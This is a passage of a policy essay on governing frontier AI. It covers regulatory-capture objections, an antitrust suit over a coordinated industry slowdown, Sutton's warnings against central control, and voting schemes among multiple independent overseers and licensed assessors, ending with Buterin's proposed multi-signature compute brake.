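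Axios reported in December that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates. This has some force as an argument about power. If complying costs $100 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but half for a company with $200 million. Limiting the law to frontier companies protects small ones only until they become serious competitors, which is when the established companies would most like to hold them back. But the waiting period starts when a model advances the frontier, so it slows the leader most and lets others catch up.

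In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects more to the companies' power than to the government's. He agrees that competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself. His criticism applies more to the September proposals and OpenAI's essay than to a law with an independent agency.

Ben Goertzel, who founded the decentralized AI network SingularityNET, grants in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026) that some of the worry about AI is reasonable, but he rejects the idea that safety comes from getting AGI "into the right hands". He thinks good and evil describe how people and organizations behave under pressure, not what type they permanently are. In his view, any company or country can become grandiose or too intent on protecting itself, especially when it struggles with others for limited resources.

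If that is right, no one can be trusted to control AI without someone else to check them. This is a sound argument against giving one company or one government sole control. But it supports a slowdown as much as it undermines one, because companies racing for chips, staff and customers are in just the kind of struggle that Goertzel says makes organizations dangerous. He also writes that self-interest and elitism are mixed up with the sincere worry, but those motives have no bearing on whether an agency with the power to block training would make people safer.

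### The suit against slowing down together

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared, rivals were agreeing to compete less, which would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The plaintiffs object to "collective restraint" by private agreement, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules (Fortune).

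A court would first have to decide whether four executives who publicly supported an idea had agreed to anything. If they had, their good intentions might not help them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court answered that they should take this argument to Congress.

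The suit exposes a problem for decentralized cooperation because outsiders can't easily tell whether an agreement to slow down protects the public or just saves the companies money. Companies with different goals that agree to slow down for their mutual benefit, without any authority telling them to, are doing what Sutton recommends, but they are also doing what a price cartel does. Competition law, which is meant to limit concentrated private power, treats private agreements among rivals as suspect, so each company is left to slow down alone or ask for a public rule. In this case, the law makes public authority more necessary. Amodei had anticipated the problem and wanted the government to mediate talks between companies, or at least permit them.

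### Sutton's list, item by item

In Edmonton, Sutton called four things central control. The table sorts them into shaping a model, oversight and regulation, and shows which of them need a single authority.

| Sutton's example | Kind of control | Does it need a single authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letters | Regulation, if governments act on them | Not for one company's pause. A pause for all companies needs a law or an enforceable agreement, and a worldwide pause needs a treaty. |
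| Alignment | A developer shaping its own model | No. Each developer can choose its own principles. |
| Limits on computing power | Regulation | Each country needs one common limit. Several countries can enforce a limit jointly. |
| Safety | Mostly oversight, with some regulation | Not for testing, monitoring or repairs. A minimum standard for everyone needs a public authority. |

The best-known pause letter, published by the Future of Life Institute in 2023, shows how voluntary and government-imposed limits can overlap. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

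None of the four examples requires one authority to run all AI, though any of them could lead to that. A government could demand that every developer instil the same political opinions in its AI and call it alignment, or set a compute limit and exempt its own laboratory. Sutton's warning is useful against such versions, but it isn't a reason to reject all four examples, because the danger he describes comes from rule by a single authority.

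### Markets and their police

Decentralized economies also depend on authorities. The strongest counterexample is the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, studied by the economic historian Avner Greif. These Jewish merchants employed agents in distant ports, where a court was often of little use. They shared news, and if an agent cheated one merchant, the others refused to hire him. This was the main way they kept a large trading network honest for generations.

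Excluding a cheat from the network takes away only its future business there. If membership is worth 100 to an agent, the threat of exclusion can deter it from stealing 50, but not from stealing 1,000 and leaving. The threat has no effect on someone who wants to release a virus and never planned to trade. Societies use police for these cases because police can stop people whether or not anyone does business with them.

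Markets also need protection from companies that come to dominate them. By the early twentieth century Standard Oil controlled most of the oil refining in the United States, and smaller competitors could do little about it. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that broke it into 34 companies, so a central authority made the market less centralized. Hayek opposed planning, but he thought competition needed a carefully designed legal framework.

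A society of AI agents would also need enforcement, as the bonds, registers and circuit breakers in Google DeepMind's proposed market suggest. Its enforcers would have to be stronger than its strongest member, whether an agent or a company. But enforcers that strong could also oppress everyone else, which is the danger Sutton fears from central control. Rejecting authority can't remove this danger because the society would still need enforcers, so the practical problem is how to divide the power to enforce.

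### Several overseers instead of one

Suppose an overseer decides whether a company may train a new model. The overseer has a 10% chance of blocking a safe model, through error or abuse, and a 10% chance of allowing a dangerous one. The table shows what changes if three such overseers decide independently.

| Rule | Safe model blocked | Dangerous model allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 10% | 10% |
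| Any one of three can block | 27% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must agree to block | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree to block | 0.1% | 27% |

Majority rule among overseers reduces the risk of both too much control and too little. A single overseer can't reduce both risks just by becoming stricter or more lenient. The benefit disappears if the overseers aren't independent. Three overseers who rely on the same test, or owe their jobs to the same president, are little better than one.

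The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would use several overseers in a different way. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that favours the bill, private organizations would assess the largest developers. The Department of Commerce would license these organizations and set standards for their skill and independence, but would intervene directly only if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Government experts would no longer have to understand every company's work, which also partly answers Hayek's objection.

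Competition between assessors could backfire if developers were free to choose among them. Suppose five assessors each have an 80% chance of catching a dangerous flaw. A developer that tries all five and shows the government only the best result will get a pass 67% of the time. If the government assigns two at random and both must approve, the flaw gets through only 4% of the time. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could choose whichever agency gave the best rating.

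A law can also divide oversight among several bodies. Amodei models his embedded evaluators on bank examiners, who work inside a bank and see how it operates. If evaluators can report but not block, an agency can block but not prosecute, and a court can overturn the agency's decision, an abuser would have to win over more than one of them. State laws and lawsuits add overseers that the agency doesn't control. Several layers of organization can then correct one another, as in Ostrom's long-lived commons.

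All this takes time, and a swarm of agents can do great damage in a few hours. A law could let any one of three overseers order a halt of a few days but require two of them to extend it. A mistaken halt would then do fairly little harm, and no single overseer could keep a company closed.

Buterin has suggested a brake of this kind for the whole world. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he says he would first make people liable for the harm their AI systems do. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. To keep running, industrial-scale AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Any of the three could stop all the chips by refusing to sign. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the bodies couldn't shut down one country's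 chips while leaving another's running.
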